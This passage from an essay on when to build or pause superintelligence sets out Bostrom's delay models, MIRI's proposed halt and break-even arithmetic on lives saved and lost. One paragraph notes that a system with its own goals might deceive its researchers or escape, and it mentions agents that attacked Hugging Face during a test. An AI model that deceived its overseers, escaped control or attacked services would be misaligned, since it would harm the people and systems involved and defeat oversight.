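which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk. Few would stake their lives on a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and Bostrom's later models allow for this caution. The figure also depends on reversing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

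A more realistic question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and waiting gains little if safety hardly improves.

In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, suppose the risk of disaster is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. Waiting is worthwhile until more people would die during another year of delay than it would save. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies, in his model, that one person in 40 dies each year. The best delay is then about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 percent.

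However, 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in the model. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a ten-year delay. At 0.75 percent, the same calculation gives a delay of about 19 years and a remaining risk of 7 percent. The best delay probably lies between that figure and the model's, because death rates will rise as today's population ages. Even for people now alive, the best delay may therefore be longer than Bostrom's models suggest.

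He would often have developers build the AI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. MIRI's draft would stop developers before they trained such a system. The better choice depends partly on whether the system has its own goals, since it might then deceive the people studying it or escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

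People also have different interests in the timing. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to gain from a safer superintelligence in 20 years, while a healthy teenager can wait that long and still benefit.

All of these results count only people who already exist. In a preface to the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. In 2003, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

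### A rough break-even

How much a halt must lower the risk can be estimated without a full model. Suppose that 0.75 percent of people die each year, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, and that a halt delays it by ten years:

0.75 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.75 percent of lives

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the halt must cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 3.75 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it causes. A fall from 20 to 16 percent would be just enough. The ten-year pause in Barnett's calculation cut the risk by only one point, well short of that threshold.

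Each row below changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|
| The original example | 3.75 points |
| AI could prevent only one death in ten | 0.75 points |
| Those saved live 10 more years, while a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person | 0.94 points |
| Future generations together count nine times as much as everyone now alive | 0.375 points |
| The halt lasts 30 years | 11.25 points |

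Anyone who doubts AI's medical benefits should therefore require much less from a halt before supporting it. The one-in-ten figure could be right even if advanced AI proves excellent at medicine, because a halt sacrifices only the lives that the forbidden AI would have saved and the permitted AI would not. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could keep developing AI for diagnosis and new drugs.

Counting future generations lowers the figure because a catastrophe would prevent their lives, while a temporary halt would mostly delay them. But if the halt became permanent, future generations would also lose the benefits of AI. If AIs that replaced humanity had lives as valuable as ours, as Barnett thinks possible, a catastrophe would destroy less value and the figure would rise again.

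These figures still leave out the chance that the halt fails. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without a halt and 5 percent with one that holds. If the halt breaks down, the risk rises to 25 percent, because secret projects race ahead with fewer precautions. With a chance *q* that the halt holds, the average cut in risk is

15 × *q* − 5 × (1 − *q*)

The halt's chance of holding, *q*, must be above about 44 percent for it to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 3.75 percentage points. A 27 percent chance is enough for someone who needs a cut of only 0.375 points because they count future generations. But if the chance is below 25 percent, the halt makes a catastrophe more likely, and counting future generations strengthens the case against it.
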